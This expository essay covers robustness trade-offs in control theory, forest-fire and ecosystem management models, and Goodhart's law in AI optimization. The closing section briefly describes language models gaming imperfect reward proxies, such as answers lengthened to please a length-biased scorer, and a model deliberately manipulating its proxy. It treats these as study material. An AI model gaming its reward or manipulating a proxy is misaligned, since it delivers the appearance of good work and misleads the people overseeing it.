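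Because the integral fixes the total but not the peak, a poorly designed controller may concentrate its amplification at one frequency. A better controller can then improve both performance and stability margin. The trade-off becomes unavoidable once the designer has spread the amplification evenly over all the frequencies the hardware can handle.

### An aircraft that was almost too unstable

Stein explains that a designer cannot make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over the integral's infinite frequency range, because the loop would have to follow the design precisely at high frequencies, where real hardware bends, lags and does things nobody modelled. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to fit below the *available bandwidth*, the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed.

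Stein applied this to the X-29, an American research aircraft that its designers had deliberately made unstable. The tail of a stable aircraft has to push down to balance the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight, so reducing stability makes the aircraft more efficient. Stability is a form of slack, since it reduces performance in ordinary flight and matters most when the controls fail. Without working controls, the pilot of an X-29 had to eject. The designers wanted only slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the instability became severe at lower speeds, where $p$ reached about 6 per second. At that rate, a deviation doubles every 0.12 seconds.

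To estimate the best possible peak, Stein assumed a simple shape for $|S|$. It rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, which is roughly where good performance ends. It then stays flat at $M_s$ up to the available bandwidth $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

$$\Omega_1(\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M_s = \pi p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_s = \exp\!\left[\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right].$$

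For the X-29, $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$, so the peak is about 1.73. That guarantees a phase margin of about 34 degrees, while the military specification required 45. If the designers had wanted good performance up to $\Omega_1 = 10$, the peak would have been 2.06 and the guaranteed phase margin would have fallen to 28 degrees. To guarantee 45 degrees with $\Omega_1 = 3$, they would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82, twice what they had.

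This does not strictly prove that a phase margin of 45 degrees was impossible, because a loop's phase margin can exceed the minimum implied by its peak. But Stein worked out a realizable loop with roughly this shape, and its phase margin was 35 degrees. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the specification.

According to Stein, the teams argued for years because they relied on formal optimization tools that hid the limit. Such a tool suppresses errors as far as its model allows. If the model omits the hardware's limits, the tool puts the amplification at frequencies where the real loop can't support it. This fits the premise that stronger optimization removes protection. But the limit came from the aircraft and would have been the same for a controller tuned by hand.

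### NASA's reassessment

In 2025 NASA returned to these calculations because it had another unstable aircraft to control. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, examined six detailed models of the X-29. They cover three flight conditions, each with the normal digital controller and a simpler analog backup. The guaranteed margins in this table follow from the peaks:

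| Flight condition | Controller | $p$ | Peak sensitivity | Guaranteed phase margin | Actual phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach | Normal | 1.51 | 1.3 | 45° | 49° |
| Landing approach | Backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | 45° | 46° |
| Mach 0.7 | Normal | 2.86 | 1.8 | 32° | 45° |
| Mach 0.7 | Backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | 34° | 39° |
| Mach 0.9 | Normal | 5.12 | 2.7 | 21° | 35° |
| Mach 0.9 | Backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | 29° | 35° |

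The peaks rise with instability, as Bode's integral suggests, and the lowest phase margins are close to Stein's 35 degrees. But Stein's formula gives a peak of only 1.6 for the Mach 0.9 condition, so by that measure the aircraft was less robust than he estimated.

The two Mach 0.9 rows compare performance and robustness almost directly on one aircraft. The normal controller suppresses errors up to about 13 radians per second and has a peak of 2.7, while the backup suppresses them only up to about 6.5 and has a peak of 2.0. Their phase margins are almost identical, so an engineer who checked only phase margin would have missed the difference.

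Grauer also corrects Stein's account of the available bandwidth. Stein's figure of 40 radians per second was right, but the main limit was the actuator, which began to lag at about 20. Stein had attributed the figure to fuselage bending and the speed of the flight computer, but NASA's records show that bending began at about 70 and that the computer was fast enough. In the backup controller at Mach 0.7, the actuator and basic control law gave an available bandwidth of about 25, which sensors and filters reduced to 16. The designers then added compensation for the lag, which raised it to about 40. Grauer integrated the sensitivity numerically for all three versions and got the same total, 9.587, which is $\pi$ times the growth rate.

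The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware. Good design provided some of the bandwidth the X-29 needed. An engineer who started by using the actuator's 20 radians per second in the formula would have predicted a peak of about 3, which is too pessimistic.

NASA's newer X-59 has a long, thin body meant to soften the sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29 at worst, but its structure starts to bend at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Grauer checked 203 flight conditions and found that Stein's formula, with values based on the hardware, underestimated the peaks, but the gain and phase margins were adequate. By then, NASA had settled on lower requirements than the generic military ones, which are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life. Grauer concludes that the method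 gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and prefers detailed models and simulations.

These margins also assume that the controls can move as far and as fast as the controller commands. In the unstable system $\dot{x} = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, once $x$ exceeds 1, it grows whatever the controller does. Stein's simulation of the X-29 limited how fast the control surfaces could move, and the aircraft followed small commands but diverged after a slightly larger one. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable fighter, crashed on landing in February 1989, and Stein cites press reports that its control hardware had not malfunctioned.

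### Designing for the worst case

If the total is fixed, a designer who wants a margin has to limit the peak. *H-infinity control* builds such a limit into the design. The designer chooses where disturbances enter the system and which outputs matter, and then sets a level $\gamma$. The controller must ensure that, for every possible disturbance,

$$\text{total squared output} \;\le\; \gamma^2 \times \text{total squared disturbance}.$$

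The permitted worst-case amplification is $\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means more protection. LQG control instead minimizes the average effect of random noise, which can be low even when the system responds strongly to one particular wave.

A limit on $\gamma$ also protects against errors in the model. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) bases this on the small-gain theorem. A model error acts like an extra feedback path, through which the system's output unexpectedly pushes on the system and changes the output again. If the controlled system amplifies by at most $\gamma$ and the error path by less than $1/\gamma$, the effect shrinks each time around the loop. The guarantee covers every error below that size at the chosen place, even if the designer does not know the error's form.

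Every system has a smallest attainable $\gamma$, which can be large. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, studied a person balancing a stick on one hand. If the person looks at the top of the stick, no linear controller can keep the worst-case amplification of visual errors below $e^{\tau p}$, where $\tau$ is the reaction delay and $p$ is the rate at which the stick falls. With a typical delay of 0.3 seconds, this limit is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and 6.7 for one of 25 centimetres. Looking a quarter of the way down the longer stick raises its limit to about 8, because the stick can then swing without visibly moving the point the person is watching. Practice can't lower these limits, though using a longer stick or looking at a better point can.

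### What worst-case protection costs on an average day

A water tank is simple enough to show the cost exactly. Let $x_t$ be the deviation of the water level from its target, let $u_t$ be the amount a pump adds or removes, and let $w_t$ be a disturbance, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

The cost at each step is $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and the rule is $u_t = -k x_t$. The standard formulas give the best $k$ for each $\gamma$. The next table compares the designs under ordinary random noise, under the worst disturbance, and with a pump that is stronger than the model assumes:

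| Design | $k$ | Extra average cost | Worst-case amplification | Pump strength that causes instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.618 | 0 | 1.90 | 3.2 times nominal |
| $\gamma = 10$ | 0.623 | 0.004% | 1.89 | 3.2 times |
| $\gamma = 5$ | 0.637 | 0.06% | 1.86 | 3.1 times |
| $\gamma = 2.5$ | 0.700 | 1.2% | 1.74 | 2.9 times |
| $\gamma = 1.5$ | 0.932 | 16% | 1.47 | 2.1 times |
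| Smallest attainable, $\gamma = 1.41$ | 1 | 24% | 1.41 | 2.0 times |

The first gains in robustness require only a very small increase in average cost. A 1.2% increase removes about a third of the avoidable worst-case amplification, while the last small improvement, from 1.47 to 1.41, raises the increase from 16% to 24%.

The last column shows a different kind of trade-off, in which the design becomes less tolerant of a pump that is too strong as it becomes more robust to pushes on the water level. The small-gain guarantee still improves, from pump errors of up to 53% to errors of up to 71%. But that guarantee has to cover every kind of pump error of a given size, and the original controller happened to tolerate an overly strong pump much better than its guarantee implied.

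Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, proved bounds on the extra average cost for a much wider class of systems. They studied controllers that face random noise together with an adversary who chooses further disturbances. When the controller measures the full state, their upper bound is proportional to

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\gamma_{\min}^2}{\gamma^2 - \gamma_{\min}^2}\right)^2,$$

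where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest attainable level. For $\gamma$ well above $\gamma_{\min}$, this is close to a multiple of $\gamma^{-4}$, so halving $\gamma$ multiplies the bound by about sixteen. Their lower bound scales in the same way. In the tank example, the actual extra cost rises about 17-fold from $\gamma = 10$ to $\gamma = 5$ and about 19-fold from there to 2.5. Another halving is impossible, because it would take $\gamma$ below its minimum.

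The amount of performance lost by making a system robust depends heavily on the system. The upper bound on this loss is large when the actuators have little influence over some part of the state. The lower bound is large when disturbances can easily move the system under its ordinary controller. For *state estimation*, the Kalman filter's task, the upper bound grows when some part of the state barely affects the measurements. Better actuators and sensors can therefore reduce the loss, as well as improve ordinary performance.

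These results are more useful for showing trends than for calculating the size of the trade-off. In one numerical example, the upper bound was several orders of magnitude above the true value. The estimation results cover only two special cases: an adversary who disturbs the state but not the measurements, and a system with a single state variable and a single measurement. Lee and colleagues give no such bounds for controllers that must both estimate the state and act on it, as in Doyle's LQG counterexample. In their simulations of that combined task, poor actuators and poor sensors together made the trade-off more severe.

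Lee and colleagues also simulated a pole balanced on a cart, with a camera watching one point on the pole. They designed the controllers using a linear approximation and tested them on the full nonlinear equations with slight random noise. The robust controller performed much better than the LQG controller at all three camera positions. Even without an attack or a change to the system's parts, the error in the approximation was enough to make the LQG controller worse, although it was optimal for the linear model. Comparing the controllers within that model had therefore overstated how much performance is lost by making a controller robust.

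### Penalizing variation in the total cost

A designer may want something between average-cost and worst-case design. Minimizing the average treats a cost that is always 10 the same as one that is 0 half the time and 20 the other half. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized earlier work by Jacobson that distinguishes the two. For a total cost $C$ and a degree of risk aversion $\theta > 0$, a common form of the criterion is

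$$J_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\theta C}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(C).$$

For small $\theta$, the criterion is approximately the average cost plus a penalty on the cost's variance. Rare, very high-cost outcomes count for more as $\theta$ increases. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the controller converges to the ordinary average-cost controller.

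In an example from Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, raising the risk-aversion parameter $\theta$ from 0 to 1.25 increased the average cost by 4.5%, from 0.320 to 0.335, and reduced its standard deviation by 8%, from 0.387 to 0.354. Raising $\theta$ further to 2 increased the average by another 15% but reduced the standard deviation by only 2%. As in the tank example, added protection was worth the higher average cost only up to a moderate level.

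The link to H-infinity control is exact in the linear case. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) shows that the risk-sensitive problem is equivalent to a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances and is penalized for their size. Greater risk aversion lowers this penalty. In the tank example, if $C$ is half the sum of the squared terms, risk aversion $\theta$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives the same controller as an H-infinity level of $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{\theta\sigma^2}$. Moving down the tank's table therefore corresponds to increasing $\theta$. From the first row to the last, the water level becomes 15% less variable, while the variance of the pump's output more than doubles.

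Past a certain $\theta$, the problem has no solution. Suppose one normally distributed disturbance $w$ with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a cost of $w^2/2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\theta w^2/2}\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\theta\sigma^2}} \quad\text{if } \theta\sigma^2 < 1,$$

and the expectation is infinite otherwise, because the penalty for larger disturbances then grows at least as fast as their probability falls. In a controlled system, the threshold also depends on how well the best controller can limit the damage. Beyond it, every controller has an infinite score, so the criterion can't rank them. Control theorists call this "neurotic breakdown". In the tank, it happens at $\theta\sigma^2 = 1/2$, exactly where $\gamma$ reaches its smallest attainable value.

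### How far these results extend to AI

The claim that improving a language model in one area must damage it elsewhere, through a "waterbed effect", rests only on an analogy with Bode's integral, which is not a theorem about neural networks. A language model that answers questions has no loop response $L$ and no unstable modes to add up, and nobody has shown that its errors across different tasks have a fixed total. Training can make a model better at many tasks at once.

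The limits matter when a learned program controls a physical system. If a neural network is flying an unstable aircraft and the aircraft deviates further than its actuators can correct, the deviation will grow whatever the network does. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) derives a lower bound on the information that measurements must supply. The measurements can be nonlinear, as the output of a trained vision system would be, but the controlled system must be linear.

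Zhang and colleagues studied the training process itself, using reinforcement learning methods that improve a linear controller in small steps. For the ordinary regulator, the objective being minimized rises to infinity at the edge of instability, so a search that keeps lowering it in small enough steps stays away from that edge. When they added an H-infinity limit, the objective stayed finite at the boundary of the permitted region. A search can therefore cross the boundary and lose its robustness guarantee while the objective is still improving, which is a precise example of hidden fragility in a learned controller, although only a linear one. They proved that two of their three methods stay inside the boundary automatically, so the effect of further training depends on the algorithm as well as the objective.

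In early work on robust reinforcement learning, researchers also borrowed the idea of an opponent, training a controller against a second agent that chose the disturbances, as Zhang and colleagues recount. This method works with neural networks, but it lacks the linear theory's guarantees because the second agent may fail to find the worst disturbance.

Claims of robustness need to name the disturbance, even for systems these equations don't describe. An H-infinity guarantee specifies where a disturbance enters, how large it may be and which outputs it may affect. The tank example shows that protection against one disturbance can reduce tolerance of another. Similarly, training a language model to withstand misspelled or reworded questions gives no assurance that it will withstand false documents or a faulty tool.

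## Models of forests and ecosystems managed for yield or stability

A feedback controller protects a system by measuring and correcting it. Other protections, such as firebreaks in a forest, have to be in place before anything goes wrong, so the designer has to choose where to put them. Firebreaks take up land that could grow timber, and they help only if they are near the fire. Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson used a simple model of this choice to introduce *highly optimized tolerance* (HOT), their theory that optimized systems are robust to expected hazards but fragile to unexpected ones.

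### A forest on a grid

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a square grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds one tree or none. A single spark then lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to any trees directly above, below, left or right, then to their neighbours, until it has burned the whole connected *cluster*. The *yield* is the share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

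$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cells with trees before the fire and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share burned.

Planting more trees raises the yield until clusters of trees start to join up. In a forest planted at random, this happens suddenly, when about 59% of the cells hold trees and a single cluster stretches across the grid. Beyond that density, the yield falls toward zero. A random forest can therefore yield at most about 0.6.

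A designer can do much better by arranging the empty cells into unbroken lines, which act as firebreaks. The best arrangement depends on where sparks are likely to land. If the designer knows exactly which cell a spark will hit, leaving that cell empty prevents the fire. If sparks are equally likely to hit any cell, the best layout divides the forest into patches of equal size. Carlson and Doyle chose a very uneven pattern, in which about 93% of sparks land in one corner that covers a sixteenth of the grid.

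They searched for good layouts in two ways. The first method filled the grid with trees except for straight lines of empty cells, and found the best number and positions for those lines. The second started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This second method is a weak form of optimization, because when the grid is 90% full it compares only about 100 places for the next tree, while the number of possible layouts at that density has more than 100 digits. It still produced yields above 0.9.

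In these layouts, the firebreaks are close together in the corner where sparks are common and far apart elsewhere. Most fires are therefore small, but occasionally a spark lands in one of the large patches. This gives the fire sizes a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a fire falls only slowly as its size increases. Carlson and Doyle chose a spark pattern without a heavy tail, so the tail in the fire sizes comes from the optimization.

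### One extra tree, or a different pattern of sparks

The yield can depend heavily on a single cell. In a smaller example, a grid of 1024 cells has one vertical firebreak, with 256 trees to its left and 736 to its right, and 95% of sparks land on the left. The average fire burns $0.95 \times 256 + 0.05 \times 736 = 280$ trees, so the yield is $(992 - 280)/1024$, or about 0.70. If a tree then grows in one of the firebreak's 32 cells, the density rises by a tenth of a percentage point, but every fire burns the whole forest and the yield falls to zero.

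A gap does less damage in a forest with many patches, because it joins only two of them. If sparks hit those patches with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their sizes are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the gap increases the expected loss by

$$p_1 s_2 + p_2 s_1.$$

The increase is greatest where a small patch often hit by sparks borders a large one rarely hit. Optimizing for an uneven spark pattern creates such borders because it makes patch sizes uneven.

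Carlson and Doyle also considered sparks that don't follow the pattern the designer assumed. If a layout is optimized for a bell-shaped pattern but sparks are equally likely everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones. A patch ten times as large is ten times as likely to be hit, and the largest patches are the ones the designer expected sparks to miss.

One extra tree makes little difference to the random forest, and because it has no specially protected places, it does not matter on average where sparks land. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) draws the same contrast, describing the optimized forest as extremely fragile to changes in the pattern of lightning. But the random forest's yield is steady only at a poor level, so it is a weak argument for leaving things to chance. It is more useful to compare the optimized forest with one designed less aggressively.

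Carlson and Doyle say that a designer can protect a forest against flaws or multiple sparks by giving up some yield, and that engineers commonly "back off from the peak yield". Their example is a layout with fewer trees, many of them standing alone in a checkerboard pattern where sparks are common. A tree added to an empty cell of the checkerboard forms a cluster of at most five trees with its neighbors. But the thinner forest still has a heavy tail of fire sizes, and Carlson and Doyle do not report how much less it loses than the peak-yield forest when a firebreak has a gap or sparks fall in different places.

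### The best size for each patch

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) replaced the grid with a continuous forest of total area 1, which let them derive the best patch sizes exactly. Let $p$ be the density of sparks at some place and $s$ the area of the patch around it. A spark there burns the whole patch, so each unit of land contributes $p\,s$ to the expected loss from fire.

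Firebreaks also have a cost. A square patch has a perimeter of $4\sqrt{s}$, but it shares each side with a neighbour, so it is responsible for only half of that length. If firebreaks cost $a$ per unit of length, the patch pays $2a\sqrt{s}$, which is $2a/\sqrt{s}$ for each unit of its area. With a factor $g$, close to 1, to allow for other shapes, the average yield is

$$Y = 1 - \int \left( p\,s + \frac{2ag}{\sqrt{s}} \right) d^2r .$$

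Larger patches raise the first cost and lower the second. The best size at each place is the one at which a small change in $s$ makes no difference to their sum:

$$p - \frac{ag}{s^{3/2}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \left(\frac{ag}{p}\right)^{2/3}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, the same steps give $s = (ag/p)^{d/(d+1)}$.

If one region has an eighth of the spark density of another, its patches should be $8^{2/3} = 4$ times as large, with half as much firebreak per unit of area. Protection is therefore thinnest where the designer thought fires were unlikely. The optimal design still includes a lot of protection overall, with firebreaks costing exactly twice as much as the expected fires.

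The formula also makes it possible to vary the optimization strength while holding the objective fixed. Suppose sparks are eight times as dense in one half of a forest as in the other, and three designers each have the same total length of firebreak. The first makes all patches equal. The second makes patches in the half with fewer sparks twice as large as those in the other half, and the third makes them four times as large, which is the optimal ratio. The table shows the average fire size for each design under three spark patterns, in units of the smallest patch in the optimal layout.

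| Layout | Patch size, likely half | Patch size, unlikely half | Average fire, expected pattern | Average fire, sparks even | Average fire, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patches | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Partly optimized | 1.30 | 2.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 | 2.45 |
| Optimal | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 3.67 |

In this case, stronger optimization does remove protection. As the design moves toward the optimum, fires become smaller under the expected pattern and larger under the other two. The partly optimized layout gets about three-quarters of the available benefit, and if the halves swapped, it would suffer only about a third of the optimum's extra loss. Stopping short of the optimum gives up relatively little benefit because the curve is flat near the optimum, where large changes in the layout improve the score only slightly.

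### Paying to avoid the largest fires

Measured by yield, a fire that burns half the forest is exactly five times as bad as one that burns a tenth of it. Newman and colleagues argue that this is a problem even if the firebreaks have no gaps and the sparks follow the expected pattern. For a bell-shaped spark pattern in two dimensions, they show that the probability of a fire of at least size $s$ is proportional to $s^{-3/2}$, so fires at least ten times as large are only about 32 times as rare. If fire sizes followed a normal distribution, a fire ten times the usual size would be practically impossible.

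The forester has been compared to a gambler who maximizes expected winnings. Such a gambler stakes everything on every favourable bet and eventually loses it all. A gambler who accepts a lower average return can avoid ruin.

Their alternative, *constrained optimization with limited deviations* (COLD), gives the designer a utility for each fire size instead of simply counting the trees that survive:

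$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, maximizing average utility is the same as maximizing yield. Lower values of $\alpha$ make the designer more averse to large losses. With $\alpha = -3$, for example, losing half the forest counts about 19 times as much as losing a tenth. When $\alpha$ is negative, losing everything has a utility of minus infinity, so the designer never lets one patch cover the whole forest.

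In two dimensions, the best patch sizes then satisfy

$$p\, s^{3/2} (1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the same everywhere and depends on how much firebreak is available. The extra factor hardly matters for small patches but strongly discourages large ones. Suppose patches cover 0.5% of the forest where sparks are common. In a region with a thousandth of the spark density, maximizing yield calls for patches that cover half the forest, while COLD with $\alpha = -3$ limits them to about 24%.

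Newman and colleagues measured how much yield this protection gives up on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Maximizing yield gave an average of 0.904. The average fell to 0.900 with $\alpha = -3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha = -5$. As with risk-sensitive control, the first step of protection reduced yield the least, and the second reduced it three times as much. They caution that the loss could be larger in other models, including a version of their own in which firebreaks are expensive.

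COLD supports the rival hypothesis that an optimizer will build protection if the objective rewards it. The original design allowed large fires because they were acceptable under the designer's objective, not because the designer mispredicted the sparks. Changing the objective reduced large fires with little loss of yield.

This result covers only fires under the assumed conditions. Newman and colleagues conjecture that COLD would also help when firebreaks have gaps or the spark pattern changes. Because its largest patches are smaller, a gap would create a smaller combined patch, and a spark in an unexpected place would burn less. This is plausible, but they did not test it. COLD cannot help with every change in the spark pattern, because with a fixed length of firebreak, more protection in unlikely places means less in likely ones. In the forest with two halves, if every spark landed in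 the likely half, the average fire would be 1.00 with the optimal layout and 1.78 with the hedged layout of equal patches.

### Comparing the models with real fires

Newman and colleagues also compared their formula with records of real forest fires, and it fitted badly. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the predicted probability of a fire of at least a given size falls with a slope of $-3/2$, while the measured slope is about $-1/2$. The model predicts that fires at least a hundred times as large should be 1,000 times as rare, but judging by the records, they are only about 10 times as rare. Carlson and Doyle's early simulations had given a slope of about $-1$, which matches neither. Newman and colleagues suggest that those simulations may have had too few data points.

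Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, trace the mismatch to the continuous model's assumption that patch size changes smoothly from one place to the next. This assumption works where firebreaks are close together, but the largest fires happen where firebreaks are far apart and patch size jumps at each one. To show this, they solved a one-dimensional model in which sharp cuts divide a line into segments. The slope was $-2$ for small events, as the continuous formula predicts, but $-1$ for large ones.

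A third version, the *probability-loss-resource* (PLR) model, sorts possible fires into categories and divides a fixed stock of resources among them. In two dimensions it gives the measured slope of $-1/2$. Manning and colleagues report that PLR also agrees well with data on power outages and web file sizes. The agreement depends on enough closely spaced data, which might come from combining records of many separately optimized systems. They had no clear example of real data that followed the continuous model.

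The two-dimensional PLR model and the continuous model lead to the same conclusion about where protection goes. In both, a category of fire that is an eighth as likely as another gets half as many resources and causes losses four times as large. The models differ in how often fires of each size occur.

The grid model also understates the cost of firebreaks. A firebreak one cell wide takes up only $1/N$ of an $N$ by $N$ grid, so on a very large grid a designer could eliminate nearly all fire losses while giving up almost no land. Manning and colleagues point out that real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain. The yield of 0.9 is therefore a poor guide to what a real forest could achieve.

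Even a good match with fire records would be weak evidence that optimization had caused the pattern, because other mechanisms also produce heavy tails. Carlson and Doyle regard the heavy tail as the least important feature of their model, which they say is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". The model shows that optimization can produce high yield and hidden fragility together under a few simple rules. It cannot show how many real systems behave this way, because they chose the hazard, the costs and the way damage spreads.

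Carlson and Doyle suggest a way to find out whether a particular system resembles the model. If slightly rearranging its parts, or replacing specialized parts with more random ones, radically changes its behaviour, then its performance probably depends on a special design. An engineer can test for this kind of fragility without a long record of failures. In their example, water in a straight, smooth pipe can keep flowing in orderly layers at speeds that would make it turbulent in a rough, twisted one, so the smooth pipe carries far more water at the same pressure. But this advantage is sensitive to vibration and to tiny changes in the roughness of the wall.

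### A lake that looks calmer

COLD reduces the worst losses. Managers who instead try to keep a system steady from year to year can make it less safe, as Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) found in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They simulated a polluted lake, a fishery and a cattle range, each of which can shift abruptly into a worse condition once it crosses a threshold, and may be hard to bring back.

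The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds algae. Below an input of 1.47 grams per square metre per year, the model lake stays clear. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the water and the sediment. Above 1.84 grams, the lake becomes permanently murky. These thresholds apply when inputs are steady, and random variation can push the lake out of the clear state sooner.

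Carpenter and colleagues then added a manager, such as the operator of a sewage plant, who slightly adjusts the discharge to counter the effects of recent shocks. The adjustments reduced variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years but increased it over longer ones. With them, the lake left its clear state at a lower average input of phosphorus and spent less time clear overall.

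A simpler system shows how smoothing can do this. Let $x_t$ be a deviation from the long-term average in year $t$, made up of a share $\phi$ of last year's deviation and a new random shock $w_t$ with a variance of 1:

$$x_t = \phi\, x_{t-1} + w_t .$$

With $\phi = 0$, the variance of the deviations is 1 and the variance of the change from one year to the next is 2. If the manager spreads out the effect of each shock so that $\phi = 0.6$, the variance of the yearly changes falls to 1.25, and the record looks calmer. But the variance of the deviations rises to 1.56, because several bad years are more likely to come in a row. If the shocks are normally distributed and a threshold lies 3 units above the average, the system spends 0.82% of years beyond it instead of 0.13%, about six times as many.

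Slow variation is especially dangerous in a lake because phosphorus accumulates. A heavy year followed by a light one leaves the stored amount roughly where it started, but several heavy years in a row can fill the sediment. Carpenter and colleagues compare the shift from fast to slow variation with the trade-off in Bode's integral, and for $x_t$ the comparison is exact. Smoothing cuts the variance at a period of two years to 39% of its former value and raises it more than sixfold at very long periods, while the log variance averaged over all frequencies stays the same. The lake is nonlinear, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that ecology has no equally complete theory for nonlinear systems.

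In the fishery model, a manager who kept the catch steady caused the fish population to collapse at a lower harvest rate. Slower variation and a small rise in the average catch both contributed, so this version does not isolate the effect of variance. In another version, the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks, and the population again collapsed sooner.

The rangeland model shows that controlling variation is not always harmful. If cattle eat too much grass, woody plants can take over permanently. Controlling the woody plants to reduce short-term variation in the grass made the grass collapse at a lower density of cattle. Controlling them to reduce slow variation instead made the grass vary more from year to year, but it stayed abundant at every density tested.

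Carpenter and colleagues draw on other research to describe further disadvantages of suppressing variation. Variation usually increases as an ecosystem approaches a threshold, so a manager who suppresses it may lose this warning. Variation also shows how the system behaves under different conditions, which a manager may need to know later. These arguments are reasonable, but the three simulations don't test them.

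A limitation of all three models is that they have thresholds. In a system that always returns to its previous condition, a run of bad years may cause losses without permanent damage, so the case against smoothing is weaker. The simulations therefore show that reducing short-term variance can make an ecosystem more fragile, but not how often real managers have made one more fragile this way.

### Why limiting losses helped and smoothing did harm

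Unlike the smoothing policies, COLD penalizes the loss itself and gives extra weight to the largest losses. An optimizer can't improve that score by shifting damage from common fires to rare, enormous ones, so it builds firebreaks in regions that yield maximization had left open.

The smoothing policies penalize year-to-year variation, which is only a proxy for safety. A manager can reduce it by turning fast variation into slow variation, but in these models the slow variation shrinks the safety margin and eventually carries the system across the threshold. For the same reason, less variety in a language model's outputs is not evidence that its worst errors have become smaller.

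The designs that protected the forest and the grass also made some ordinary problems worse. With a fixed length of firebreak, COLD makes patches larger where sparks are common, so everyday fires burn more trees. The rangeland managers who kept the grass abundant accepted bigger year-to-year changes. Carpenter and colleagues note that the public may resist such a policy, because people plan over a few years and want predictable supplies. An official who has to report every year has a strong reason to smooth out these changes, since the record looks calmer at once and the collapse may come only after the official has left.

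## Theory of strong optimization toward an imperfect AI objective

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also quotes a better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The managers who kept the model lake and fishery steady failed in a similar way.

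Goodhart's law is a saying and doesn't specify how far it is safe to optimize. Several groups have since proved theorems that do, but each holds only for the kind of error it assumes.

### Noisy scores and unfamiliar cases

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished. One of them, *regressional* error, comes from noise. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone will be disappointed, because height is only partly related to skill. But taller candidates are still better on average, so the coach can correct for the noise by expecting less of them.

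*Extremal* error occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the pattern. Small doses of fertilizer may make a plant grow faster, but a very large dose can kill it, and someone with data only on small doses can't tell at what dose growth stops.

*Causal* error arises when the proxy and the goal merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a program that scores a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so the program may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. *Adversarial* error arises when somebody, or the model itself, deliberately manipulates the proxy.

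If the only error is regressional, optimizing harder usually brings less than the score promises but still helps. Extremal error can undo earlier gains.

### Draining what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose objective counts only some of the features people value, when all the features draw on shared resources. Suppose there are two features, $a$ and $b$, with a budget of $a + b = 10$. The true value is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before. The AI's proxy objective is $a$.

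| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Starting from (2, 8), optimization helps until the split is even, then hurts, and by (8, 2) the gains are gone. The last step, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), does more damage than the whole decline before it because it removes the most valuable unit of $b$.

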